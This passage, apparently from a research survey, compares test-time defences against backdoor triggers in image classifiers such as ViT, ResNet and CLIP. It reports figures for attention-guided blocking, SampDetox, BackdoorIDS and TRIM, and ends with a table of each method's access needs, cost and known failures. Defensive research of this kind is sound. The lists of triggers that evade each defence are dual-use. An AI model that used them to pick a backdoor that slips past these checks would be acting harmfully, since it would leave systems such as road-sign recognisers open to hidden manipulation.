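|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 61.4% → 16.4% | 79.0% → 76.9% |
| CaiT (transformer) | 81.6% → 31.0% | 81.7% → 74.2% |
| VGG16 (CNN) | 55.0% → 49.0% | 71.6% → 59.0% |
| ResNet50 (CNN) | 34.8% → 37.2% | 73.9% → 63.5% |

On CNNs, the heatmaps miss the trigger, so blocking the areas they highlight removed useful content and left the backdoor working. The difference between network types may partly come from the heatmaps themselves, since Subramanya and colleagues used a different heatmap method for each type.

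The block worked best when it was as large as the trigger, but every size tested, from 10 to 70 pixels wide, reduced attack success. Training ViT-Base with the most influential patches removed brought attack success down to 42% before blocking and 8% after. Against WaNet, which has no single region to cover, blocking lowered attack success on ViT-Base only from 41.8% to 36.0%, compared with 39.6% when a random region was blocked.

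### Repairing the image instead of rejecting it

Successfully repairing a photo of a stop sign gives a car the label "stop sign", while rejecting the photo leaves the car without a label. Repair also makes false alarms less harmful, because a clean image may keep its correct label after the treatment, whereas a rejected image loses it. However, a failed repair lets the attack through.

Repairing whole images can lower clean accuracy about as much as rejecting some of them. SampDetox adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into pictures. On BadCLIP with ViT-B/32, it reduced clean accuracy from 61.4% to 49.3% and left attack success at 46.6%. BackdoorIDS rejected about a quarter of the clean images, leaving clean accuracy at 46.9% and attack success at 4.1%.

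Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, repair only the regions that seem to control the label. Their method, TRIM, uses a general segmentation model to divide the image into regions and ignores any that cover more than a quarter of it. It fills in each remaining region $i$ from its surroundings to get an image $\tilde x_i$, and marks the region if

$$f(\tilde x_i) \neq f(x),$$

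where $f$ is the classifier. TRIM then fills in all the marked regions together and classifies the result. The suspicious sign is a changed label, as in patch dropping, but TRIM tests whole regions one by one instead of random patches, and uses no threshold computed from clean images.

With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, TRIM cut attack success from 97.9% to 3.8%, averaged over five attacks, while clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 85.8%. On ten ImageNet classes, attack success fell from 78.5% to 5.1% and clean accuracy from 81.6% to 76.8%. The 78.5% includes an attack that succeeded on only 10.5% of images without TRIM. TRIM was less effective against triggers that differ from image to image, reducing attack success on CIFAR-10 from 98.1% to 16.3%.

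Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy say that TRIM removes blended triggers, but their main comparison used triggers of 3 × 3 pixels, so "blended" probably means a small translucent mark. A reflection over the whole photo is harder to remove, because TRIM skips large regions and filling in a small one leaves most of the reflection in place. TRIM can also miss triggers when an image contains two, since removing either one may leave the label unchanged. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge this limit, though TRIM reduced attack success to 3.5% in their two-trigger test.

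Without reuse, TRIM takes about 7 seconds to fill in the regions of one ImageNet photo. To save time, it stores its result for each region and reuses it for similar regions in later images. After 1,000 ImageNet photos, only 28% of regions still needed filling in. The match has to be strict, because a loose one probably leads TRIM to erase ordinary parts of a photo that only roughly resemble a stored trigger. On one set of ImageNet photos, clean accuracy was 79.1% without TRIM, 73.1% with a similarity threshold of 0.95, and 24.9% with a threshold of 0.80.

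### Access, cost and coverage

In the table, $T$ is the number of random trials and $N$ the number of overlaid pictures.

| Method | Access needed | Passes per image | Triggers covered | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch dropping and shuffling | Labels, some clean images | $2T + 1$ | Some local triggers, reflections | Label-Consistent |
| STRIP | Probabilities, some clean images | $N + 1$ | Strong triggers that work on any image | WaNet, triggers that differ per image |
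| SCALE-UP | Labels | 6 with five multipliers | Local and whole-image | Many false alarms on CLIP |
| TeCo | Labels | One per damaged copy, plus the original | BadCLIP, with many false alarms | Blended-Optimized, BadEncoder |
| BackdoorIDS | Embeddings | About 190 | Local, some whole-image | TrojViT, Low-Frequency |
| DetectViT | Attention weights, 64 to 128 clean images | 1 | Local and whole-image | Natural triggers |
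| Attention-guided blocking | Network internals | 2, plus the heatmap | Local, on transformers | WaNet, CNNs |
| TRIM | Labels | One per new region, plus 2 | Small local, scattered | Triggers that differ per image |
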